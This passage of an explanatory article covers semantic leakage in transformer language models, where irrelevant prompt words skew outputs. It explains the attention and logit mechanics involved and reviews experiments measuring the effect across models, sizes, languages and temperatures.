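# Mechanisms that could produce spurious prompt-to-output associations in transformer language models

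## How a word in the prompt reaches the output

Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", the language model GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". The answer is grammatical and names a real job, but nothing in the prompt except the colour suggests that job. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) collects many such cases and names the pattern semantic leakage, an undue influence of the meaning of an irrelevant prompt word on the text a model generates. In another of its examples, a model gives eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas. The irrelevant word ("yellow", "koalas") is called the concept word. To see its effect, researchers run the model again on a control prompt, which omits the concept word or replaces it with a neutral word.

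American school buses are yellow, so any large body of English text will associate the two. The link is spurious here because the model has to supply a man's job, and his favourite colour is hardly any evidence about that. Gonen and colleagues call the influence undue when prompt and output are more closely related in meaning than one would expect in natural text. This leaves some room for argument, because a writer who mentions a favourite colour just before a job may well intend a connection, and a model trained on such writing should lean a little towards yellow things. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that leakage helps to keep a text coherent.

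The model may also be sketching a character, since a man who likes yellow might really enjoy driving a yellow bus, but this cannot explain all of the associations. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation by giving the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested still leaked, as measured by Leak-Rate, the percentage of prompt pairs in which the output is closer in meaning to the concept word when the prompt includes that word than when it doesn't. Four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. Coherence with the rest of the text remains a possible explanation, but a weaker one, because a writer who mentions Henry's koalas has less reason to make eucalyptus Michael's favorite food than Henry's.

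### From token to logit

Almost all current language models are transformers, and most that generate text are "decoder-only", meaning that each position in the text can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "He likes yellow. He works as a" typically gives eight tokens, counting the full stop, with "yellow" third and "a" eighth.

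Each token selects one row from a large table of learned numbers. This row is the token's input vector, and it is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Layers read information from it and add to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

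At the start, "yellow" exists only in the stream at position 3, but the model predicts the next token from the stream at position 8. Every layer of a transformer has a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network). The MLP layer processes every position separately and holds much of the stored knowledge. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so any effect of "yellow" on the next token must pass through at least one of them.

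Information from "yellow" may also pass through other components. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the MLP layer as a kind of memory. Each of its neurons responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. At position 3, such a layer can add vectors for things associated with yellow before any head has moved information to another position. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured this for irrelevant words placed in front of a question. They found that the MLP layers' additions at those positions favoured words associated with the irrelevant ones. A head at a later position can then pick up the enriched content. The route can also be indirect. A head at "works" may collect information from "yellow", and a head in a higher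 layer may carry it from "works" to "a".

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), and the result is the logit, the score of that token as a possible next token:

$$z_w = x_{\text{final}} \cdot u_w$$

Here $x_{\text{final}}$ is the final residual stream at the last position and $u_w$ is the output vector of token $w$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

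$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Producing "school bus driver" takes several rounds. Once "school" is in the text, it makes "bus" more likely even without "yellow", so the effect of "yellow" is easiest to isolate at the first token. Even there the isolation is imperfect, because "school" can also begin "school teacher".

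### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention head does two separate things. It chooses positions to read from, and it moves content from them. The choice takes the form of an attention pattern: a set of weights, summing to one, with which the head reads from the positions available to it. For the last position, the head computes a query vector from that position's stream and a key vector from the stream at each position $j$. The weight on $j$ is

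$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i} e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A position whose key fits the query well gets a large weight.

The head write is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, made from the content of the positions it reads:

$$\text{head write} = \sum_j a_j \, x_j W$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ when the head reads it, and $W$ is a matrix belonging to that head, which determines which part of the content moves and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are completely separable. They suggest a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all attention patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen. In a transformer with only attention heads, and ignoring normalisation, the logits of the second run are a linear function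 of the input tokens.

This separation can produce spurious associations by itself. Elhage and colleagues examined one-layer models in which one head reads from "keep" and helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head moves the same content from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often saw such unwanted combinations in the weights, and presumed that larger models still have them but partly mask them by other means.

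Because the attention weights sum to one, raising the attention on one position takes attention away from all the others. Changing the content that a head moves from one position leaves the contributions of the others unchanged, as Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. This difference between the two operations matters for any test.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

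The final residual stream is a sum: the last token's input vector, plus every head write, plus every MLP output at that position. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits in the same way, and each head's share splits further by the position from which the content came:

$$z_w = e \cdot u_w \; + \; \sum_{\text{heads } h} \sum_{\text{positions } j} a_j^h \,(x_j^h W^h) \cdot u_w \; + \; \sum_{\text{MLP layers } m} y^m \cdot u_w$$

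In this formula, $e$ is the input vector of the last token ("a" in the example), and $y^m$ is what MLP layer $m$ adds at the last position. Researchers call the method direct logit attribution. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used the version with source positions to measure separately what a head draws from different parts of a prompt. In the example, this version gives a single number for what a particular head contributes directly from "yellow" to the logit of "school".

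The MLP terms are harder to divide by position, because an MLP layer is nonlinear and responds to everything in the residual stream at once. *DePass* (2025) addresses this by splitting the hidden vectors into one additive part per input token at the start and carrying the parts through the whole forward pass, so that they still add up to the logit at the end.

The formula omits a normalisation step. Before comparing the final residual stream with the output vectors, the model typically subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Ferrando and colleagues note that these operations are linear, apart from a constant shift, if $\sigma$ is treated as a constant. One can then absorb them into the output vectors. But $\sigma$ depends on all the contributions together. When one component writes a larger vector,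 $\sigma$ grows and the shares of all the others shrink, a coupling that *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes as zero-sum. The usual remedy is to record $\sigma$ during the run and hold it fixed.

With $\sigma$ fixed, the shares and the constant add up exactly to the model's logit. But a component's share is not the exact effect of removing its direct contribution, because removing it would also change $\sigma$. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, on 1,000 stretches of text. They compared each head's share with the change in the logit when the head's write was subtracted from the final stream. The two differed by 49% of the average size of that change. In a version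 of the model retrained to work without normalisation, the difference was zero. An error of about half the effect is a reason not to read much into small differences between heads.

The split is still useful for changing a model's output. Zeng and colleagues applied it to prompts in which the developer's system instruction conflicts with the user's request, such as "answer in English" against "answer in French". They identified the heads in which the user's words contributed more to the predicted token than the system instruction did. In those heads, they scaled up the content from the system instruction and scaled down the content from the user's request. On the simplest prompts, the share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5%.

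### Lift

The quantity to explain is the lift: the change in a token's logit when the concept word is added to the prompt.

$$\text{lift}(w) = z_w(\text{concept prompt}) - z_w(\text{control prompt})$$

Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7 if nothing else changes. Kukreja and colleagues report that placing the sentence "Germany's capital city is Berlin." before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8. Placing the unrelated sentence "Computers are useful." there lowered it by 1.1.

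Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an increase in the logit for "school" means little until it is compared with the increase for another job, say "nurse". Chen and colleagues used this kind of comparison. They took the log-odds of female against male pronouns after a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." and subtracted the log-odds after "Someone was walking down the street." The shift towards the stereotyped gender averaged 0.66 across four open models and 124 concepts, which nearly doubles the odds. When the person shopped at the store instead of walking past, the shift was 0.81.

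Since each logit is a sum of contributions, the lift is a sum of changes in contributions. The last token is "a" in both prompts, so the term $e \cdot u_w$ cancels, apart from a slight difference in $\sigma$. Part of the effect may lie outside the terms for the position of "yellow". Attention to "yellow" is taken from other positions, so their terms change too. The five tokens after "yellow" may also have picked up some of its content in earlier layers, and the formula attributes that content to them. Chughtai and colleagues warn that attribution by source token mostly makes sense for short prompts and can mislead in longer ones, where models store information on intermediate tokens.

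Kukreja and colleagues found both kinds of change in the same heads. They divided each head's write into a part from the irrelevant words and a part from everything else. The extra push towards words like "Computers" came mostly from the irrelevant words. Support for "Berlin" fell mostly because the question's own words contributed less. They caution that direct logit attribution measures how well a write lines up with an output vector, not the write's causal effect.

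### Where the candidate causes enter

Five causes could give "school" a lift or turn a modest lift into an answer, and each has its place in the formula.

- Overlap between the vectors of related words enters through the dot product with $u_w$, because content that stands for "yellow" can also score above zero against the output vectors of words close to it in meaning.
- Next-token priors learned from training text enter through the terms that "works as a" supplies, which set the logit of every job title before the colour counts for anything.
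- Associations stored in the weights enter through the MLP layers, either at "yellow", where they add related content for heads to move, or at the last position, where they react to what the heads have brought.
- Heads that copy from the prompt enter through $W^h$, when that matrix turns the content of a token into a push for the same token; the resulting rise in the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the prompt is called contextual entrainment.
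- Attention spread over irrelevant words enters through $a_j$, since softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero.

Copying, vector overlap and attention spread all affect the same product (weight times content times output vector), so a single term may involve all three. Priors, by contrast, are also present in the control prompt, and their simplest form, the direct term, cancels out of the lift. Priors can still determine whether a given lift is enough to make "school" the top candidate.

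Several mechanisms can also add up to produce one output. Chughtai and colleagues found this in a more orderly task, recalling facts from prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of". Four mechanisms contributed to the right answer, and most of them could not have produced it alone. Some attention heads retrieved facts about the subject regardless of the question. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of these heads still raised the score of "basketball". If leakage works in the same way, the output "school bus driver" may have no single cause.

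### Why the output alone cannot identify the cause

The output depends only on the sum of the contributions to each logit, so different mechanisms can produce the same association. Suppose that "yellow" in the prompt raises the logit of "school" by 1.2 (all figures are invented). In one model, a head gives "yellow" an attention weight of 0.3 and moves content that adds 4.0 to the logit per unit of weight. In a second model, the weight is only 0.1, but the content adds 12 per unit. In a third, the heads add nothing to the logit directly. They move information about "yellow" to the last position, where an MLP layer adds a vector that raises the logit by 1.2. If the other logits are equal, all three models give the same probabilities. The problem is in the attention in the first model, the content that the head moves in the second, and the MLP weights in the third, so a remedy for one may not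 help the others.

Networks that behave alike can compute their outputs differently. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probability distribution for every input at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay therefore cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. For the same task, one attention head was enough to carry the answer in one run, while another run needed five. The two runs were 99% and 97% accurate.

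When two explanations predict different outputs, the output from a well-chosen prompt can still help decide between them, as it did for the character-sketching account in the experiment with Henry and Michael. The five causes here are harder to tell apart because, for "He likes yellow. He works as a", each can make a job associated with yellow more likely.

Examining a model's internals narrows the possible explanations for its behaviour but does not guarantee a unique one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in trained MLPs, many different circuits (subsets of the network's parts) reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could support several valid interpretations. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the choice of intervention, such as activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run with its counterpart from another to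 see whether the output changes accordingly.

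## What experiments on leakage have found

A single answer such as "school bus driver" fits all five candidate causes, but a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit results from many prompts and models. If leakage also occurs in other languages, for instance, a cause that depends on particular English words cannot fully explain it.

### How Leak-Rate works

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts by hand, with concept words from categories such as colours, animals, food, songs and occupations, as well as some idioms. They chose words with clear associations and prompts that call for short answers, so that people would mostly agree on whether an answer was related to the concept word. Where they could, they used a very simple control prompt, such as "His favorite food is" for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". Longer prompts needed a fuller control, so the control for one that began "She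 went on a field trip to the zoo" left out only "to the zoo".

The study covered 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The other ten were five pairs of Meta's Llama models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers ran each prompt up to ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5). The model divides its logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

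A separate program then estimates how close each output is in meaning to the concept word. Call the concept word $c$, the output with the concept word in the prompt $t$, and the output of the control prompt $k$. Each pair of outputs gets a score $s$, and Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage:

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(c_i,t_i) > \text{sim}(c_i,k_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal} \\ 0 & \text{if } \text{sim}(c_i,t_i) < \text{sim}(c_i,k_i) \end{cases} \qquad \text{Leak-Rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

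Here are four invented pairs, with invented similarities:

| Concept word | Output with concept word | Output of control | Similarity with concept word | Similarity of control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | school bus driver | teacher | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1 |
| koalas | eucalyptus leaves | pizza | 0.61 | 0.12 | 1 |
| doctor | "Imagine" | "Imagine" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| green | accountant | gardener | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |

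The scores add up to 2.5, and 2.5 divided by 4 gives a Leak-Rate of 62.5%.

Gonen and colleagues used three measures of similarity. BERTScore matches the tokens of one text with those of the other. SentenceBERT and an OpenAI embedding model each turn a whole text into one vector, and the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. All 13 models scored well above 50% on all three measures. GPT-4o scored 76.9% by BERTScore, 70.4% by SentenceBERT and 85.0% by the OpenAI embeddings. The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of model. Scores by BERTScore ranged from 66.8% to 78.1% across the models, while GPT-4 alone scored 61.2% by SentenceBERT and 84.4% by the OpenAI embeddings.

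Chance alone gives a Leak-Rate of 50%, so a score of 76.9% does not mean that 76.9% of the answers leaked. If a share $p$ of the pairs always leaks and the rest are coin tosses, Leak-Rate is $50 + 50p$, and 76.9% corresponds to leakage in about 54% of pairs. That is still a lot, but the researchers designed the prompts to provoke leakage.

Two native English speakers who did not know the study's purpose also judged which output in each pair was more related to the concept word, with "neither" allowed as an answer. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% for the automatic measures. The raters agreed fairly well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well with BERTScore (0.39). This suggests that people see the leakage too, but that the automatic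 measures are unreliable for any single pair.

### What makes leakage stronger or weaker

In all five Llama pairs, the instruction-tuned model leaked more than its base model. Measured with BERTScore, leakage rose from 69.6% to 78.1% for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It rose only from 70.4% to 71.5% for Llama 2 with 13 billion, the one pair in which the difference was not statistically significant. One possible explanation for the increase is that instruction tuning changes the model's next-token priors.

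Greedy decoding produced the most leakage in the Llama models, and higher temperatures generally produced less. Any cause that acts on the logits would produce this pattern. If the concept word raises a token's logit by $\ell$ relative to a rival's, it multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\ell/T}$ at temperature $T$. An increase of 1.2 multiplies the odds by 2.2 at a temperature of 1.5, by 3.3 at 1 and by 11 at 0.5. At 0 (greedy decoding), the increase matters only if it changes which token is most likely, and the results suggest that it often does. High temperatures also make both outputs more random, which pulls Leak-Rate towards 50%. The GPT models showed no clear trend, but Gonen and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's temperature setting works as expected, since it gave varying outputs even at 0.

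The literal meaning of an idiom in a prompt can leak into the model's output. In one prompt, a woman "gave him the green light" for a project and he later sent out invitations in a coloured envelope. GPT-3.5 made the envelope "bright green to match the theme of the project". After "The woman was as cold as ice", GPT-4 had the narrator go to the library to read about cryogenics. A less convincing example is a prompt in which a woman "got cold feet" and the next day "got hurt in her", to which GPT-4o added "ankle". Most continuations of that sentence name a body part, and "ankle" is a likely one even without the idiom.

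Leakage also crosses between languages. The researchers translated the prompts into Hebrew and Chinese and made mixed versions that began in one of these languages and ended in English. Given "He likes koalas" in Hebrew and "His favorite food is" in English, GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". Human raters put its Leak-Rate between 70.6% and 78.4% across the two languages and the two mixtures, about the same as in English. The large Llama 3 model scored 66.5% in Chinese and 61.5% in the Chinese-English mixture. Its Hebrew was too poor to evaluate. The automatic measures were less useful here. For GPT-4o's Chinese output, SentenceBERT gave 48.9% and OpenAI's embeddings gave 80.8%. They probably differed because SentenceBERT was trained mainly on English.

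Leakage also occurs in longer texts. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o set it in a coastal town and had her collect shells. The BERTScore Leak-Rate for 23 such names was 78.7%. It is harder to call this influence undue, because a human storyteller might well choose a beach setting too. The influence is odder in recipes, where a user who wanted to cook in a blue pan got blueberry pancakes.

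### Concepts that belong to someone else

For the experiment that included Henry's koalas and Michael's favourite food, Chen and colleagues wrote 246 concept prompts in 21 categories, each in three configurations. One used a pronoun throughout ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"), one repeated a single name, and one gave the concept to Henry and asked about Michael. The nine models in which Henry's liking for koalas affected the completion about Michael's favourite food were the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

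Their gender experiment weakened the connection between concept and person further. For example, it compared walking past a cosmetics store with shopping there. The 124 concepts ranged from shops and sports to academic fields. When a concept was merely present, the shift in log-odds was 81% as large as when the person engaged with it directly. This share ranged from 63% in Qwen 2.5 7B to 92% in Mistral 7B. On average over the four base models, 119 of the 124 concepts shifted the odds towards the stereotype even when they were only present.

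The written answers also changed. When the person merely encountered a female-associated concept, the share that named a woman rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts and all nine models, merely encountering a concept had 73% of the effect of engaging with it.

Some of the indirect sentences do contain evidence of gender. "Someone saw an online ad for a cosmetics store" is evidence because advertisers target their audiences, and "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse" may be weak evidence because friends are often of the same sex. This could inflate the 81% somewhat, but it probably does not explain most of it, because in other sentences the person only waits for a bus in front of the cosmetics store or drives past a sports club.

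### Leaked sentiment

A prompt's mood can leak into the output, as can its subject. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) placed a positive, neutral or negative sentence before an unrelated opening. For example, they put "I received a heartfelt compliment from a stranger", "I walked down the hallway" or "I lost my keys on the way here" before "Her passion is". They wrote 60 such sets by hand and generated 200 more automatically from web text. They used a sentiment classifier to estimate whether the output was closer to the mood of the added sentence than the output for the opening alone.

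All 12 models tested, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, leaked more often than not. Leakage rates ranged from 65% to 77% on the handwritten prompts and from 61% to 82% on the automatic ones. Negative sentences leaked more than positive ones, especially in base models.

The effect of instruction tuning depended on the prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning lowered sentiment leakage from 74% to 65% on the handwritten set but raised it from 61% to 66% on the automatic set. The trend in Gonen and colleagues' five Llama pairs may therefore not hold generally.

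Köprü and colleagues also told the instruction-tuned models to ignore any irrelevant information in the prompt. Across six models and two sets of prompts, the leakage rate rose in six cases, fell in four and stayed the same in two. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that prompting can reduce the leakage.

### Model size

If leakage comes from learned associations, one might expect small models to leak less, because they have learned fewer. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* tested this on four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours. The Leak-Rates, in per cent, were:

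| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 billion | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model leaked least in three of the four columns, but the 3-billion model leaked more than the 7-billion one, also in three of the four. Much of the difference came from the 3-billion model's repetition. After a cake with "tangerine orange icing", it made the candles tangerine orange as well. Leak-Rate counts this as leakage, but it also counts harmless repetition, such as later calling a house painted green a "green house". The two smallest models tended instead to ignore the colour. The 0.5-billion model had the woman see a tree in the yard whether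 the house was charcoal black, emerald green or coral orange.

Other studies found different trends. Köprü and colleagues measured semantic leakage of 83% on their handwritten prompts in the Llama base model with 1 billion parameters, and 69% in the one with 8 billion.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found instead that leakage rose steeply with model size. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A reader model then saw two stories, written with different secret words, and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would score 50%. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. But each model read its own stories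 by default, so a small model may have scored badly because it was a poor reader. The choice of reader does affect the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched 87% of DeepSeek V3.2's stories correctly, while DeepSeek itself matched only 78%.

These results do not form a trend that an explanation must fit, but they show that leakage is not confined to small or old models. Among the frontier models of early 2026, Llama 4, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 all scored 78–79% despite being told to keep the word secret, and none of the stories contained the word itself. When the word was "violin", a story by Claude Sonnet 4.6 featured "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". GPT-5.4 scored 42%, significantly below chance, which suggests that its stories avoided the word's associations rather than ignoring them.

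### What Leak-Rate can miss

Leak-Rate measures the direction of each difference but not its size. Suppose the similarities for "school bus driver" and "eucalyptus leaves" in the invented table above fell to 0.19 and 0.13, just above those of their controls. The average difference in similarity would drop from 0.16 to slightly below zero, but Leak-Rate would still be 62.5%. A model with many faint leaks can therefore score higher than one with fewer, stronger leaks. Köprü and colleagues make the more basic objection that comparing the similarity of single words with that of whole sentences assumes the two occupy comparable spaces of meaning.

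The control prompt causes another difficulty. "He likes yellow. He works as a" differs from "He works as a" by a whole sentence, so the comparison mixes the effect of "yellow" with the effect of any sentence about what a man likes. A third prompt with a neutral sentence would separate them:

$$\underbrace{z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{bare}}}_{\text{measured}} = \underbrace{(z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{effect of the word}} + \underbrace{(z_{\text{neutral}} - z_{\text{bare}})}_{\text{effect of a sentence}}$$

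Suppose the logit of "school" is 3.0 after "He likes yellow.", 2.2 after "He likes mornings." and 1.8 with no first sentence (invented figures again). The measured lift over no first sentence is 1.2, but only 0.8 of it comes from the word "yellow". No word is perfectly neutral, so averaging over several comparison words would be better.

Chen and colleagues describe a control of this kind, which replaces "koalas" with "animals", but the templates they list for the koala prompts omit the whole sentence. Köprü and colleagues had neutral sentences in their data but measured sentiment leakage against the opening alone.

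In the gender experiment, the mere presence of a neutral concept, such as a coffee shop, moved the log-odds towards female pronouns by 0.11 to 0.23, depending on the model. Female-associated concepts moved them by 0.91 on average and male-associated ones by 0.40 in the other direction. A general push of about 0.25 towards female pronouns would explain the difference between those two figures, and the shift seen with neutral concepts accounts for a good part of that push. Averaging over both kinds of concept cancels the push, so the 81% is more trustworthy than the separate female and male figures.

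Leakage also appears between prompts that differ only in the concept word, so the missing sentence does not fully explain it. In the same template, a Llama 2 model gave bamboo as the favourite food of a man who likes pandas and cheese for one who likes mice. The test by Holtzman and West also avoids the problem, because both stories come from prompts with a secret word. However, an instruction not to mention violins makes violins relevant. Without that instruction, four of five models scored 97–100%, but the prompt then read only "Your word is 'violin'", which a model could reasonably take as a request to write about one.

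### What the findings imply for the causes

Terra Blevins, a co-author of the school bus study, blames next-word training. She told Beeker in an interview for *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information* that much of what models learn this way is "very surface level", and that concepts become entangled inside the model. Her explanation combines associations in the training text with overlap between vectors. The experiments did not test either directly, but they do make some causes more plausible than others.

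Copying seems to add to leakage in some models without being its main source. "Eucalyptus" does not appear in the koala prompt, so contextual entrainment cannot explain why it becomes more likely. If copying were the main cause, colour prompts that ask for another colour should leak more than those that ask for something else, such as a job, because the model could repeat the colour it was given. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* predicted this but found the reverse. Averaged over the four models, the BERTScore Leak-Rate was 67% when the answer was a colour and 74% when it was not. Only the 3-billion-parameter model, which produced the tangerine candles, clearly fitted the prediction.

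The mixed-language prompts count against any cause tied to particular words. English text about eucalyptus will seldom contain the Hebrew word for koala, so word co-occurrence alone could explain little of the association. More probably, the model converts the Hebrew word into content that it shares with the English one, and that content favours "eucalyptus". If the model had fully replaced the idiom "green light" with the idea of permission, the colour should not have leaked into the output, so some of the literal content of the single word must survive. However, copying the word "green" could also explain the green envelope. The cryogenics answer is better evidence because it does not repeat the prompt.

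The prompts that switch from Henry to Michael help narrow down where the failure occurs. In a decoder-only model, the processing at "koalas" cannot depend on Michael, because his name comes later. The model can account for the change of person only at later positions, where attention heads select information from earlier tokens and later layers process it. Leak-Rate barely falls when the person changes, so this filtering must be weak. This makes it more plausible that leakage comes partly from attention spread over irrelevant words and from a failure to link attributes to the right people.

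Holtzman and West told models to focus on a second word to avoid thinking about the secret one. In Llama 4's stories, the secret word became undetectable (51%), while the second word leaked at 71%. They take this as behavioural evidence that attention drives leakage. But telling a model to focus on a word also makes that word relevant to the task, and the stories alone cannot show whether the attention weights changed.

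Strong next-token priors seem mainly to reduce leakage. When asked for a short joke, Opus 4.6 told the same one about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words, and no model's short jokes leaked. If the opening of a stock joke leads its nearest rival by 5 logits, raising the rival by 1.2 still leaves odds of about 45 to 1 against it. The tree in the yard may have the same explanation. Strong priors can thus hide a lift inside the model, so a Leak-Rate near 50% does not prove that the concept word had no effect.

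The findings do little to distinguish vector overlap from associations stored in the weights. Both explanations predict that mentioning koalas will lead to "eucalyptus" in either language, whether the name is Henry or Michael, and at any temperature. They differ in whether the content of "koalas" already scores well against the output vector of "eucalyptus" or does so only after an MLP layer adds to it.

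## Overlap between the vectors of related words

A model may link "yellow" to "bus" because their vectors point in similar directions. Anything that strengthens "yellow" inside the model would also slightly strengthen "bus", even when the prompt gives no reason to mention a bus. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

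The overlap could be in three places:

- Input vectors. If the vector that the model looks up for "yellow" resembles the one for "bus", layers that respond to "bus" will respond weakly to "yellow" as well.
- Internal features. A feature is a property that the model represents as a direction in the residual stream, such as "this text is in French" or "this is about vehicles". When two features share part of a direction, the presence of one looks like a faint presence of the other.
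- Output vectors. Content that raises the logit of "yellow" also raises the logit of any token with a similar output vector.

Some models use the same table for input and output vectors, so the vectors of any two words overlap equally in both. Overlap between English input vectors cannot explain all leakage, since leakage also occurs from Hebrew to English. Overlap between internal features could explain this cross-language leakage too, if both languages activate the same features.

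### How overlap changes a logit

The effect of output overlap follows directly from the formula for a logit. Suppose that "yellow" in the prompt adds a vector $d$ to the final residual stream. With the normalisation held fixed, each token's logit changes by the dot product of $d$ and its output vector:

$$\text{lift}(w) = d \cdot u_w = |d|\,|u_w| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and the output vector $u_w$. As an example, let every output vector have length 1, and let $d$ be three units long and point along the output vector of "yellow".

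| Cosine with "yellow" | Lift | Odds against a token with no lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ("yellow" itself) | 3.0 | multiplied by 20 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | multiplied by 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | multiplied by 1.35 |
| 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | multiplied by 0.74 |

If "school" starts out half as likely as "nurse", but has a cosine of 0.4 with "yellow" while "nurse" has a cosine of 0, "school" ends up about 1.7 times as likely as "nurse".

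Real output vectors differ in length, and at the same angle a token with a longer vector gets a larger increase in its logit. The vectors may also share a component that adds the same amount to every logit. This doesn't affect the probabilities, but it raises the cosines between the vectors, so it is better to subtract the average output vector before comparing words.

$d$ has to come from a component that writes content resembling the output vector of "yellow", such as a head that copies from the prompt. Overlap only spreads the resulting increase in the score of "yellow" to words with similar output vectors. "Yellow" itself gets the largest increase, and other colours may well get a larger one than "school". The model doesn't answer "He works as a yellow" because that continuation is so unlikely to begin with.

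### How much overlap is unavoidable

In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 vectors can all be at right angles to one another. Vocabularies are much larger. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, for example, trained models of that width with 49,152 tokens. Some of the output vectors must then overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a lower bound on the largest overlap among $N$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions:

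$$\max_{i \neq j} |u_i \cdot u_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}}$$

With these figures, the bound is about 0.015. In the example above, a cosine of 0.015 would give a lift of 0.045, which would raise the odds by less than 5%. Even if all the vectors pointed in random directions, the largest cosine among the 1.2 billion pairs would be only about 0.1.

Liu and colleagues also measured the output vectors of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the width, as expected if crowding caused most of it. But an average over all pairs is little guide to the few pairs of related words, and crowding does not explain a cosine of 0.4 between two words.

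The width of the output layer also limits which combinations of logits a model can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if the true next-token probabilities vary in too many independent ways for the width, the model must get at least one context wrong, however good its other layers are. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" as an example of how this can happen. Suppose that the step from "man" to "king" is exactly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Since output vectors are the same in every context, it follows that for any prompt

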